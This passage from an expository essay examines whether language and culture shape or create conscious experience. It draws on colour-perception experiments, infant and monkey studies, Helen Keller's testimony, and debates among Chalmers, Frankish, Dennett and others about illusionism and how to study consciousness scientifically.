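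This is the strongest experimental evidence here that language affects perception. Participants reported only the direction of the triangle, so naming its colour could not have told them the answer. The brain response also came too early to reflect a considered judgement. However, the effect is small, about three percentage points, and the statistical evidence for a difference between the language groups is modest (p = 0.029). Researchers also disagree about the timing. Aizenman and colleagues cite brain-wave studies in which colour categories mostly matter later, at stages connected with attention.

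The title refers to visual consciousness, but the experiment measured report. Participants counted as having caught the triangle if they said they had at least a slight impression of it and gave the right direction. In Block's terms this is access consciousness. He could say that people also experienced some of the triangles they missed, as he says of the unnoticed drill. If they did not, then knowing Greek gave some people a few experiences that they would not otherwise have had. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that language creates an experience. Still, it concerns which of many fleeting shapes an already conscious person becomes aware of, and German speakers caught well over half of the triangles.

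A simulation suggests how learning words could affect colour perception. *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* compares "Russian" and "English" versions of an artificial network modelled on the brain. The Russian version represented two shades of blue as more different from each other than the English version did (11.9 against 7.9 on the study's measure), while the two versions treated shades of green alike. Vocabulary can therefore change how a system represents a colour, but the simulation does not show what anyone experiences.

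### Colours before words

Babies seem to group colours into categories before they learn colour words, which suggests that these categories don't come only from language. In a study published in 2017, Alice Skelton and colleagues tested 179 babies aged four to six months. They showed a baby one colour until it was familiar, then showed that colour together with a new one. Babies prefer to look at new things, so a baby who looks longer at the second colour is treating it as different. By using 14 colours, the researchers could work out which ones the babies grouped together. According to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*, the groups were red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

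Brain measurements are consistent with this. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) measured blood oxygen in the brains of babies aged five to seven months while a display alternated between two colours. Areas towards the back and sides of the brain responded more when the colours were green and blue than when they were two greens, although the physical differences were matched.

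Neither result shows that the categories are innate. The babies had already lived for several months among people who dress, decorate and choose toys by colour, and those in Skelton's study all came from one culture. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *The origin of color categories* and test macaque monkeys, whose colour vision is almost identical to humans'. In more than 200,000 trials in total, four monkeys saw a colour and, less than a second later, had to look at the matching colour among four options. If a monkey has a category, its mistakes should drift towards the middle of that category, just as a person who half remembers a turquoise might choose something closer to a typical green. In humans, such mistakes reveal about four shared categories.

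Further modelling showed that uneven spacing between the colours on the standard scale explained the monkeys' mistakes better than the two colour categories, one around peach and one around teal, that the mistakes had first suggested. One monkey seemed to have a category that the others did not share. Garside and colleagues concluded that the ability to form colour categories is probably innate, but that members of a group need something like language to arrive at the same ones.

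Monkeys can also acquire categories without any words. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, spent nine years training two monkeys to associate 12 shapes with particular colours, drawn from six hues. In a separate matching task, each of these monkeys showed between four and six biases in its mistakes, compared with two in monkeys without the training. Feibes and colleagues could not fully separate true categories from uneven spacing, but the result suggests that a long history of having reasons to care about certain colours is enough to produce some categories. This is a problem for Sellars's claim that all awareness of sorts is linguistic, at least if "awareness" covers a monkey's habit of treating colours as alike.

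The studies of babies and monkeys test how they sort colours and tell them apart. The results make it very likely that creatures without language see differences between colours, but don't show whether seeing those colours is like anything for them. Few people doubt that it is, though their confidence doesn't come from these experiments.

### When the words are lost

In 2019 Katarzyna Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues described a patient who, after a stroke, could no longer name colours reliably but could still sort them into categories. So an adult can group blues together without retrieving the word "blue". This counts against a strong reading of the Russian experiment, on which colour categories last only while people have words available for them.

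Other patients fit the opposite view better. Akbarinia (2025) cites a 1999 case of a patient with impaired language who had trouble sorting colours. *Semantic impairment disrupts perception, memory, and naming* reports that patients who are losing their general knowledge of the world can still detect small differences between hues, but perceive and remember colours less well near the boundaries between categories. Children, by contrast, get better at remembering colours near these boundaries as they grow up, while their ability to detect small differences stays the same.

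Brain damage seldom removes only words, so a patient who sorts colours badly may have lost more than vocabulary. All these patients had also learned their colour words long before they fell ill, so Siuda-Krzywicka's patient shows that colour categories can outlast their names, but not that they could have developed without them. The most important finding about experience is that all the patients could still see fine differences in hue, even after losing much of what they knew.

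### Learning to notice together

The colour experiments involve words that people learned as small children. Anthropologists have also studied how people learn from one another to notice qualities. Nicholas Harkness, who wrote the entry on qualia in the *International Encyclopedia of Linguistic Anthropology*, calls qualia "cultural emergents", meaning sensuous qualities that arise from a group's practices but that its members take to be raw and immediate.

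One of Harkness's examples is wine talk, which the linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein studied. Harkness argues that such vocabularies can come to produce the qualities they are meant to describe. For example, a newcomer at a tasting might hear others call a wine flinty, search for flint in the next sip and eventually find it, after which the flintiness seems to have been there all along. Other groups learn to hear speech as soft, oily or sweet. Nancy Munn found that people on the island of Gawa, in Papua New Guinea, valued related qualities in activities as different as sailing, gardening and eating.

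Harkness also argues that such qualities seem ineffable because people overlook the conventions through which they learned to feel them, and so feel them as immediate. To talk about a quality, people have to put it back among words and comparisons, and then something always seems to be missing. He agrees with Dennett that the qualities are public and relational, and he thinks this dissolves the philosophers' problem and leaves anthropologists with fieldwork to do.

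Ethnography of this kind is good evidence that communities train people in what to attend to, how to describe it and what to value, but weaker evidence about perception. An observer at the tasting cannot tell whether the wine now tastes different to the newcomer or the newcomer has only learned what to call the same taste. Dennett found this difficulty with Chase and his coffee. Blind tastings could help a little, because trained tasters who can distinguish wines that beginners confuse have learned more than a vocabulary.

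Harkness's examples don't address the existence of experience. The newcomer who searched for flint, for instance, could already taste the wine. Harkness distinguishes his concept of qualia from philosophers' intuitions about the subjective properties of consciousness, so his account of why flintiness seems intrinsic to the wine doesn't explain why drinking it feels like anything.

### Joseph and Helen Keller

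People without language could help show whether experience itself needs it. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described Joseph, a deaf boy who had no language when they met and had just entered a school where he could learn to sign. Fernando and colleagues, quoting Sacks, report that Joseph could draw and learn tic-tac-toe, but took everything literally, could not grasp the idea of a question, and seemed to have no sense of the past. Sacks described him as living entirely in the present. Fernando and colleagues conclude that without signs or words people lack the tools for reflecting on their own experiences.

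That may be true, but it is a claim about thinking. Sacks was struck by how much Joseph seemed to feel, and contrasted the boy's anguish at what he lacked with the contentment of dogs. If Sacks was right, Joseph could suffer from having no language before he had any words for suffering. Sacks inferred this from the boy's manner, as everyone does with a crying baby, and may have read some of his own ideas into it, but he was at least observing Joseph while the boy still had no language.

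Helen Keller described her life before she learned language. An illness left her blind and deaf at nineteen months, and she was nearly seven when her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. In *The World I Live In* (1908), Keller wrote, "Before my teacher came to me, I did not know that I am." She called that period a time of nothingness, "unconscious, yet conscious", and said that consciousness first existed for her when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me".

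Keller's words sound much like Jaynes's theory of an inner self built out of language, and constructivists could cite them as strong evidence, but in the same passage she says that she felt anger, satisfaction and desire before she learned language. She remembers smelling rain, feeling the discomfort of being wet and running to shut the window as she had known others do. Since she felt that discomfort, she was conscious in the sense that matters for the hard problem. She says she lacked the knowledge that she was a self with thoughts and wishes, which is closer to what Jaynes meant by consciousness than to phenomenal consciousness.

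Her testimony is also weak evidence for either side. She wrote it some twenty years after Sullivan arrived, using a well-read adult's concepts to describe a time when she had none, and she may have been reconstructing what that time must have been like. People with ordinary hearing and sight remember very little from before the age of three or four, so a sense of blankness about early childhood doesn't show that the child felt nothing.

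Keller was also not entirely without language. She had heard speech for a year and a half before her illness, and as a small child she invented signs, such as miming the cutting of slices when she wanted bread. She and Joseph both grew up among people who looked after them, so neither was raised in the total isolation that Dennett imagined. An experimenter could not ethically raise anyone that way.

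### Influence without creation

The evidence supports a modest cultural influence on the character of experience. The triangle experiment is the best laboratory evidence, and wine talk makes a larger influence plausible where people practise for years. The Russian distinction between two blues, the most famous case, now adds little. These findings are compatible with realism about experience, since Block accepted from the start that culture affects what experiences are like. The studies concern colour, taste and sound, and none tested whether a toothache feels different to people with different words for pain.

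No result supports the claim that culture creates experience. The colour experiments could not support it, because they compare people who can all see and so can detect only a difference between one experience and another. To support the claim, researchers would need to find that people who lacked certain words or customs also lacked a feeling, and they would need a sign of that feeling other than what people say about it. Babies, monkeys and children like Joseph can't describe their feelings, but they cry, flinch and look for comfort much as speaking people do, which is why most observers take them to be in pain. A constructivist can answer that such behaviour might occur without any feeling, but then the constructivist could not use it to help show when a child begins to feel.

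These tests bear even less on the claim that culture constitutes experience. Greek and German speakers differ in their brains as well as in their communities, and the brain waves that Maier and Abdel Rahman recorded are a sign of the difference in brains. A realist who allows for cultural causes would expect culture to influence experience through the brain.

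## What dependence on language would mean for the hard problem

The colour experiments gave little reason to think that experience depends heavily on language, but better evidence could change this. Suppose, then, that each of the four things involved in a toothache did depend on language and culture. The consequences for the hard problem would be roughly these:

| What depends on language and culture | What this would change | What would still need explaining |
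|---|---|---|
| The word "quale" | How philosophers phrase the problem | Why the tooth hurts |
| The belief that the ache has a private, inexplicable quality | Perhaps how much the belief counts as evidence | Why the tooth hurts, unless the hurting is an illusion too |
| The particular character of the ache | The explanation of why people's aches differ | Why any brain state feels the way it does |
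| The fact that it hurts at all | Where to look for the cause of pain, or for part of what pain is | How customs, or a brain that customs have shaped, could produce a feeling |

### Where a belief comes from

The history of the word matters least, since a patient can ask why the drilling hurts without having heard of qualia.

The history of the belief looks more damaging, since people often lose confidence in a belief when they learn that it is peculiar to one time and place. But the concept of a bacterium has a local history too. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, made unusually strong lenses and wrote to the Royal Society in London about the tiny creatures he saw through them. This history doesn't discredit the concept, because it includes the bacteria themselves, which Leeuwenhoek would not have seen if they had not been under his lens.

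Witches did not cause the belief in witches. When a cow died, villagers blamed a neighbour, and they would have done so whether or not anyone could cast spells. Tracing the belief in qualia to Descartes or to English grammar is not enough to support Rorty's comparison of qualia with witches, which also requires showing that people would believe in qualia even if there were none.

### The debunking argument

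Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a *debunking argument*. It starts from how people come to hold certain beliefs and concludes that the beliefs are unjustified. Richard Joyce, for example, argued in 2006 that moral beliefs are unjustified because they result from evolutionary pressures. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, sets out a version about consciousness:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
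2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The first step rests on the idea that physical processes produce everything a person says. A patient's zombie duplicate would complain of an ache with the same conviction, so the ache seems to contribute nothing to the patient's own complaint. The second step rests on the idea that if consciousness plays no part in producing the beliefs, they could be true only by luck.

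Cultural accounts such as Singer's could supply only part of the explanation that the first step requires. Chalmers distinguishes *problem reports*, such as "I can't see how consciousness could be physical", from mundane reports, such as "I am feeling pain now". Singer's account may help to explain why a patient with toothache thinks that the ache is immaterial, but not why the patient thinks that the tooth hurts. The hard problem arises as soon as one admits that the tooth does hurt. Anyone who wants to debunk the problem has to explain the mundane reports as well, without appealing to experience.

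Chalmers defends the reality of consciousness without denying that people's reports have a physical explanation. One of his replies is that "independent" has several senses. A neuroscientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing only processes in the person's brain, and those processes could occur without a table. The belief is still well founded if a table caused it. So the second step is plausible only if consciousness neither causes nor helps explain people's beliefs about it, and a physical explanation does not show that. If pain is a process in the brain, as physicalists think, a description of the brain may already describe the pain. Chalmers is drawn to the view that consciousness underlies physical processes and produces their effects, though he admits that it is hard to see how it could play exactly the right role.

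The same reply applies to a cultural explanation. Adults teach the word "hurt" to a child who is crying over a grazed knee. If the pain is part of why the child cries, it is also part of why the child comes to believe that the knee hurts, no matter how specific the word is to the child's culture.

Chalmers concedes that this leaves some discomfort, which he states as a separate argument about coincidence. If the processes that make people believe in consciousness could have occurred without it, people seem remarkably lucky to be right. A dualist can say that laws of nature connect brain processes with experiences, but then it seems lucky that the laws are as they are. Under other laws, people might have said exactly what they say now and felt nothing, or felt pleasure whenever they complained of pain. One way to remove the luck would be a theory on which only consciousness could lead people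 to believe in it. Chalmers regards finding such a theory as a research project. The debunking argument is therefore most threatening to someone who thinks that experience is non-physical and has no effect on what anyone says.

### Treating experience as an illusion

Illusionists welcome the argument. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, compares consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If someone seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to allow for it, try to explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends the third approach to consciousness. In his view, introspection gives people a partial and distorted picture of complicated brain states, so these states seem to have simple qualities they lack.

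Frankish uses a debunking argument that Chalmers described in 1996 but did not endorse. For example, if causes that have nothing to do with UFOs fully explain why people believe in them, that is a reason to think there are none. Even philosophers who think experience is non-physical widely accept that physical causes explain what people say about it.

Frankish has another argument that does not assume that experience would have to be non-physical. He says that when something resists physical explanation or appears from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is generally that it is an illusion. Scholars have sometimes been wrong to dismiss an anomaly, as when they rejected reports of stones falling from the sky. But other people could examine those stones, whereas nobody else can examine a person's ache. Goff agrees that aches are private in this way but still believes they exist.

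Frankish leaves open how much of the illusion comes from culture. He suggests that the concept of a phenomenal quality may combine an ability to recognise a certain inner state with a general theory that such states have simple, intrinsic qualities. People might be born with the theory, work it out for themselves or acquire it from their culture. Someone at a séance who speaks of "that kind of ectoplasm" also combines recognition with theory. They may be recognising muslin, but "ectoplasm" refers to nothing. If the theory about inner states is cultural, people elsewhere might recognise the same states in themselves without taking them to have qualia.

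However, an illusion that came entirely from culture ought to be easier to lose. A villager who stops believing in witches no longer sees a neighbour as a witch. Frankish says that people convinced that phenomenal properties are illusory remain strongly disposed to judge that they have them. He suggests that evolution may have built the illusion in, though meditation or hypnotic suggestion may partly dispel it. In *House of Mirrors*, Kammerer (2026) also argues that brains generate the illusion. He considers it stronger and much harder to grasp than a perceptual illusion, and proposes a framework called Meta-Cartesianism to explain why.

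Culture is therefore more likely to explain why some people find an ache inexplicable than why they think it hurts. Many lay people in the surveys saw no hard problem, but it would be very surprising to find a community whose members doubted that toothaches hurt.

Chalmers and Frankish agree that only *strong* illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, can dissolve the hard problem. A *weak* illusionist accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists but denies that it has certain properties, such as being ineffable, and so still has to explain why there is any feeling. Chalmers has written that "if I were a materialist, I would be an illusionist".

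### Knowing an ache by having it

Chalmers argues against strong illusionism from the premise that people sometimes feel pain. Strong illusionism implies that nobody does, so he concludes that it is false. He models this on G. E. Moore's proof of an external world, in which Moore pointed to his hands. An illusionist can reply that their theory predicts people will find it obvious that they feel pain. Chalmers accepts this prediction but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that they find it obvious. He admits that the illusionist has the more interesting side of the exchange. *How can you be so sure?* (2022) argues that his defenders cannot maintain that the premise about pain has the kind of support it needs.

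Realists often find this support in *acquaintance*, a direct awareness of an experience that a person has just by having the experience. Chalmers uses it against the second step of the debunking argument, holding that acquaintance justifies the belief that a tooth hurts, whatever caused the belief. *The paradox of phenomenal judgement and the case against illusionism* also appeals to acquaintance to explain how such a judgement could be justified even if the experience did not help cause it. If this is right, a person with a toothache doesn't infer the pain from anything, so a critic has no inference to attack, and the cultural history of the belief is irrelevant to whether it is justified.

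Frankish objects that acquaintance cannot do what realists want, because even if it were certain, that certainty would not extend to anything a person thought or said. To think or talk about an ache, a person has to represent it mentally, and any representation can be wrong. Chalmers can reply that no separate representation is needed, since a pure phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to. But Frankish doubts that containing a thing is enough to represent it, because a sign does not represent iron just by having iron filings in it.

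Beghetto (2024), in *The Realist Dilemma*, makes a related objection to the philosopher Anna Giustina's claim that a basic form of introspection gives infallible knowledge of experience. Beghetto argues that if Giustina's notion of infallibility is modest, illusionism remains coherent, but if it is strong enough to exclude illusionism, it becomes doubtful that this form of introspection is infallible.

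These are good objections to the claim that people know their experiences infallibly. A realist could make the weaker claim that having an ache gives someone a very good reason to believe in it, though not a guarantee. This would answer a critic who says that the belief rests only on custom, but the realist would still have to argue against illusionism.

Acquaintance with a toothache can at best support the belief that the tooth hurts. People reach the further belief that neuroscience will never explain the ache by reasoning, as Levine did, or pick it up from others. If a community taught its members to call their aches inexplicable whether or not they were, the members' agreement would not be evidence of an explanatory gap. Levine's argument would be unaffected, since anyone can examine it, including people who first accepted its conclusion because they were taught to.

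### Aches that differ between communities

Suppose that people who grow up with different words for pain feel different aches. Researchers might then explain why one person's ache throbs and another's stabs by how each learned to attend to pain and how this changed the brain. Levine would still ask why either kind of brain activity feels the way it does. That explanatory gap would remain even if we knew how the two brains came to differ.

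Such a finding might still weaken one of the intuitions that Chalmers lists, that someone else might experience red when he experiences green, although the two behave alike. That possibility is easiest to believe if the quality of an experience has nothing to do with a person's habits and associations. If aches changed whenever people learned to react to them differently, their quality would seem less able to vary independently of the reactions. A dualist could still say that a law of nature links the two, so it would not follow that the quality consists in the reactions.

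### Widening the explanation beyond the brain

The remaining possibility is that experience itself depends on culture. Kurthen (1999), in *The gap into dissolution*, distinguishes naturalistic theories, which try to close the explanatory gap, from deconstructive ones, which treat the hard problem as a pseudo-problem to be dissolved. His proposals with Grunwald and Elger are deconstructive. One is to widen the explanation from the brain to society, as we do when explaining the value of a banknote.

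Once we know what people will exchange for a banknote, there is nothing left to explain about its value. For pain, there does seem to be something left. Suppose that Mary, in her black-and-white room, also learned every fact about how people outside use the word "red" and the customs they attach to the colour. She would still seem to learn something when she saw a red rose. Similarly, anyone who can conceive of a single zombie should be able to conceive of a whole village of them, with our language and customs surrounding pain but no feelings. If such a village is conceivable, nobody can deduce feelings from customs any more than from the firing of C-fibres.

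A constructivist who accepts that phenomenal consciousness exists, and says that culture produces it, still faces the explanatory gap. Explaining why the firing of C-fibres hurts in someone who grew up among people who talk about pain is no easier than explaining why it hurts at all. If culture only causes the brain to develop a certain organisation, the constructivist has to explain why a brain organised like that feels anything. If customs are part of what pain is, the constructivist also has to explain which customs, and why those produce a feeling when the customs that give banknotes their value do not.

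The constructivist can reply that the village of zombies is impossible. If being in pain is the same as seeming to be in pain, and how things seem to people consists in how they judge their own states, then villagers who make the same judgements as we do also have the same feelings. Explaining how they came to make these judgements would then completely explain their pain. But this reply depends on defining pain by what the mind does. Chalmers argues that anyone who accepts consciousness only in this functional sense is a strong illusionist, because our ordinary concept of a feeling is not a functional one. If he is right, constructivists should compare qualia with witches, as Rorty did, rather than with money.

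They could reject Chalmers's claim about the ordinary concept, but then they would need to explain why pain puzzles people when money doesn't. Nagel made a similar complaint in 1970 about the theory that words for mental states stand for functions. He said the theory left it "a complete mystery" why the problem of other minds had ever bothered anyone.

### Waiting for experience to change

Kurthen and colleagues' other proposal is that experience may change until it no longer raises the hard problem. In 1998 they expected neuroscience to bring this about. They thought philosophical arguments over the explanatory gap end in contradictory intuitions that further argument cannot resolve. But if the features of consciousness depend on how people describe it, new descriptions from neuroscience might alter those features. They therefore advised neuroscientists to keep studying the brain activity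 that accompanies experience, and so prepare the new descriptions, rather than try to refute the argument for the gap.

People might stop caring about the hard problem, but that would not solve it. If a village loses interest in who put up its standing stones, the question still has an answer. Some questions do deserve to be dropped, such as what lies north of the North Pole, but only because we can say what is wrong with them. Kurthen called the modern interest in experience narcissistic, but that does not show what is wrong with the hard problem.

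Kurthen and his colleagues hold that a change in people's attitudes could change the experience itself. If everyone gave up money, there would be no current exchange rates to explain, but historians could still ask why a currency collapsed a century earlier. Similarly, if aches stopped having a puzzling character, people could still ask why their grandparents' aches had one. So even a complete change would at most prevent new cases of the problem.

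It is also hard to describe without absurdity how people could lose feeling altogether through a change in language. If, over several generations, people replaced "it hurts" with talk of nerve activity but still winced, asked for anaesthetics and comforted children who fell over, they would seem only to have different words for pain, like Rorty's Antipodeans. We can easily imagine them also sitting calmly through dental drilling without an anaesthetic, but then they sound like people who have lost their sensitivity to pain, and we would look for a cause in their nerves or brains. We would not usually say that their pain had ceased because people had abandoned an old theory of the mind.

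Kurthen needs the feeling to fade because the description changes. This claim is not self-contradictory, but it runs into trouble in particular cases. A baby born into the last generation that talks about pain cries when teething, and a baby born fifty years later cries in the same way. Neither has learned any words. We would need very strong evidence to hold that only the earlier baby could have grown up to feel a toothache, and the later baby's growing up without words for feelings would not be enough.

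The idea that better descriptions could make the puzzle go away is much easier to accept in a more modest form. People might stop finding their aches private and inexplicable, though the aches would still hurt. This would change what people believe, and perhaps what they attend to. It would help with the meta-problem of why people find consciousness puzzling, but leave the hard problem as it was. Illusionists can easily describe a more radical change, in which people stop seeming to have qualia, because on their view nothing real would vanish. The idea therefore suits illusionism better than it suits a theory on which culture has created something real.

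### Moral concern

If culture shapes how people are conscious as well as how they understand consciousness, the hard problem might soften, but consciousness might also become a weaker basis for ethics. Michele Farisco raised this worry in 2021 on The Ethics Blog, which is run by the Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics at Uppsala. Ethicists appeal to consciousness when they decide who counts as a person and how to treat patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state. If different cultures value different conscious states, they may reach different decisions about the end of life, or about which drugs people may use to alter their minds. In that case, Farisco writes, consciousness "no longer offers a solid foundation for ethical deliberation".

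How serious this is depends on what varies. If only the concept varies, communities may disagree about why a patient matters, and they may overlook some suffering because they have no good way to talk about it. But whether an unresponsive patient is in pain does not depend on what the relatives call it, so people can still be right or wrong about it. If the character of pain varies, doctors have a reason to ask patients from different backgrounds what they feel rather than assume that everyone needs the same relief.

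The most worrying possibility is that culture creates experience, because babies, animals and people raised without language might then feel nothing. A surgeon who believed this could see little reason to give a newborn an anaesthetic. Such consequences are a reason to demand much better evidence for the view than anyone has produced, though they don't show that it is false.

Strong illusionists face their own version of the problem, because they deny that anybody in any culture has phenomenal experiences. Kammerer's *House of Mirrors* discusses the consequences for well-being and moral status. In *Sentientism Still Under Threat*, Kammerer (2024) defends the claim that these difficulties threaten *sentientism*, the view that beings matter morally because they can feel. He thinks physicalists who are not strong illusionists cannot simply ignore the threat, since every plausible physicalist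 theory has to admit some illusionism.

An illusionist can still hold that toothaches matter. Frankish denies that people are "dark inside" as philosophers imagine zombies to be, and on his account a pain still has powerful effects on what a person thinks, wants and does. Moral concern could rest on those effects, such as how badly a creature wants its present state to stop. This would cover a newborn and an Antipodean, and neither would need a concept of qualia. A sentientist will say that this account leaves out the main reason for helping them, which is that their pain feels bad.

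## Whether consciousness can be studied scientifically on each view

A surgeon deciding whether a newborn needs an anaesthetic cannot ask the patient, and scientists have no agreed test for pain that doesn't depend on what the patient says. With adults, they mostly rely on spoken answers or button presses that stand for answers. But an adult who calls an ache "stabbing" learned the word from other people, so the answer might be evidence of the ache, of the patient's beliefs about it, or mostly of the patient's vocabulary. Constructivists, realists and those who trace only the puzzle about consciousness to language disagree about how far the ache, the beliefs and the vocabulary can vary independently, and so about what an experiment can show.

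### Reports as evidence of beliefs

Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, defends a method he calls *heterophenomenology*, the study of someone else's experience from outside. A researcher works roughly like this:

1. Record the sounds a person makes, and any button presses.
2. Interpret them as statements, questions and corrections.
3. List what the person believes about their experience, without deciding whether any of it is true.
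4. Add what instruments reveal about the brain and the surroundings, and look for a theory that explains everything collected, including why the person has those beliefs.

Dennett admits that the neutrality in the third step can be creepy. If someone ran into his laboratory shouting that the building was on fire, a strict heterophenomenologist would write down that this person believes the building is on fire, and ask what that is like. But he thinks psychologists already treat reports this way. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people two drawings and asked whether they were views of the same object. People said that they turned one object round in their imagination. The time they took to answer increased in proportion to the angle between the views, as if they were turning the object at about 60 degrees a second. Other psychologists then proposed explanations without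 any inner turning, and the argument went on for decades without anyone settling it by taking people's word.

Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not merely people's judgments about them. Dennett replied that this adds no usable data. If a patient has an ache but does not believe they have it, they are no better able to report it than the scientist. If the patient believes in an ache that does not exist, the theory needs to explain the belief.

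The first half of this reply shows only that nobody can report such an ache. Scientists have evidence for many things that nobody can report. Block proposes finding out what experience is in clear cases and then applying the result to unclear ones, which would supply evidence of this kind. A method that relies on people's beliefs about their experience is also awkward for newborns, who may have no beliefs about their pain.

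Behaviour can sometimes replace verbal reports. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, describe monkeys that learned to hold down a button whenever they saw a face. Experimenters then showed a face to one eye and a house to the other. People in this situation say they see the face and the house by turns, and the monkeys alternately press and release the button. Similar brain activity accompanies the switches in both species. The button press works as a report without language, although one must still assume that an experience accompanies it.

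Chalmers prefers what Max Velmans calls *critical phenomenology*, which means trusting what people say about their experience unless there is a specific reason for doubt. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, argues that ordinary psychology already works this way. Dennett challenged both to name an experiment that their method allows and his own, heterophenomenology, forbids. Chalmers conceded that there is none and said that the methods differ in how they interpret the results. If someone denies having seen a flash but guesses correctly where it was, Chalmers thinks there is a further question whether the person saw it. On Dennett's approach, as Chalmers describes it, the flash produced a state that lets the person guess but not report, and there is little more to say. Zahavi, in *Killing The Straw Man, Dennett and Phenomenology*, remarks that heterophenomenology,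 strictly speaking, studies reports of conscious phenomena, since it is neutral about whether the phenomena exist.

### Starting from shared talk

In *Turning hard problems on their heads*, Hutto (2005) thinks Chalmers and Dennett both start in the wrong place. Chalmers wants scientists to connect first-person data, which people get by attending to their own experiences, with data about the brain. Hutto uses the argument about Wittgenstein's diarist to reply that attending to an experience sets no standard for using a word correctly, so the data cannot be purely first-personal.

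Hutto argues that they cannot be purely third-personal either. Dennett had discussed a display in which black dots move across a stationary yellow blob, but viewers say that the blob moves. He treats the moving blob as something like an object in a story the viewers tell. Hutto points out that when viewers learn of their mistake, they say, "It looked as if the blob was moving." They are withdrawing a claim and explaining why they made it, as Sellars's tie-seller learned to do. The explanation appeals to how things looked, so a scientist who accepts it is no longer neutral about whether things look any way at all. Hutto adds that scientists could not interpret people's sounds as reports of experience without taking for granted that people have experiences.

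Hutto concludes that research has to begin with what he calls the second person, the shared talk in which people tell one another that they see something red or that a tooth hurts. From there, scientists can discover the mechanisms behind seeing and pain, and learn to predict and control them. He thinks they will learn only about causes, and that no neutral description will capture what it is like to have an experience. He thinks the hard problem cannot be solved because it comes from treating experiences as a kind of object.

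The case against private data is stronger than the case against neutrality. Dennett can explain the viewers' mistake by saying that some part of the visual system signalled motion, and leave open whether that signal is an appearance of motion. Still, nobody learns what a report of pain is from a neutral starting point. Hutto's approach is weaker where we can't rely on shared talk. He expects people to remain unsure about the experiences of some animals, and of a robot that talked just as we do but was built differently, and he offers the surgeon no way to become surer about the newborn.

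### From symptoms to causes

In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea treat consciousness as a possible *natural kind*, a group of features that occur together for a single underlying reason. They recommend studying it the way investigators studied hepatitis. Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Investigators noticed that one variety spread in outbreaks, while another had a longer incubation period and was linked to blood transfusions. They looked for causes and found different viruses. A doctor can now test for a virus and overrule a diagnosis based on symptoms.

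Researchers would begin with features that go with consciousness in clear cases, such as waking adults. Bayne and Shea mention verbal report, deliberate control of behaviour and memory for events. Another is learning that one thing predicts another, which seems to need awareness of both, or at least to benefit greatly from it. Researchers would then check whether these features come and go together, for example as people fall asleep or miss a stimulus. If they do, researchers would try to find out why. The explanation might be a way of processing information or a property of neurons, which they could then look for in newborns.

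Bayne and Shea think the alternatives are worse. If scientists accept a new measure only because it agrees with people's reports, it can never correct those reports. If they accept it because a theory of consciousness predicts it, the measure is as controversial as the theory. Scientists could also replace the question, as Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues proposed in 2017, by asking whether information is available throughout a system and whether the system monitors itself. Bayne and Shea see no good argument that this does more than change the subject.

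Ian Phillips objects that researchers who begin with different features may end up with different groupings. Bayne and Shea answer that researchers agree about many of the features, and that if a kind is real, different teams should converge on it, though they admit this isn't guaranteed. Another objection, based on a remark by Peter Carruthers, is that people use words like "pain" for a felt quality, not for whatever underlies it. Bayne and Shea reply that the felt quality may itself be a natural kind, whatever people intend by the word.

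Searching brains for a property that underlies consciousness would make one form of constructivism testable. If culture causes experience by reorganising the brain, the property should be missing in newborns and appear as children learn. If culture instead constitutes experience, as it does money, the search should find no such property. But the search might also fail because consciousness is several different things, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

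The main weakness is that the clear cases are adults who can talk. The features researchers start with may therefore lead them to the cause of access consciousness. Block would say that a newborn could lack access consciousness and still feel pain. Another weakness is that finding the virus explained why patients turned yellow, but nobody knows what sort of discovery would explain why anything hurts. Bayne and Shea aim only to validate measures, and they point out that a dualist could use the same measures if experience always accompanies some physical kind.

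### Comparing patterns

Researchers can avoid naming experiences by asking people how alike two experiences are. Suppose that Anna and Ben each look at three coloured cards and rate how different every pair looks, from 0 to 10:

| | Red and orange | Orange and blue | Red and blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Ben | 3 | 7 | 8 |

The two sets of ratings are similar, but comparing them column by column assumes that Ben's experience of the red card corresponds to Anna's. To avoid this assumption, a researcher removes the labels from Ben's cards, tries all six ways of pairing them with Anna's, and adds up the differences between the ratings each time. Pairing red with red, orange with orange and blue with blue gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Swapping red and orange gives 4, and the other four pairings give at least 10. The best match, found without the labels, pairs each of Ben's cards with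 Anna's card of the same color.

Suppose that red things look to Ben the way blue things look to Anna, and blue things look to him the way red things look to her. If he is otherwise like Anna, he will rate red and orange 7 apart and orange and blue only 2 apart, so the best match will pair his red card with her blue one and reveal the swap. But if orange looked equally different from red and blue, the swap would leave every rating unchanged. The method therefore works only if the pattern of ratings is asymmetrical, and it helps to use many colours. People's ratings arrange the colours in a ring, according to *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024), whereas wavelengths run in a line from short to long, so the pattern is not just a copy of the light.

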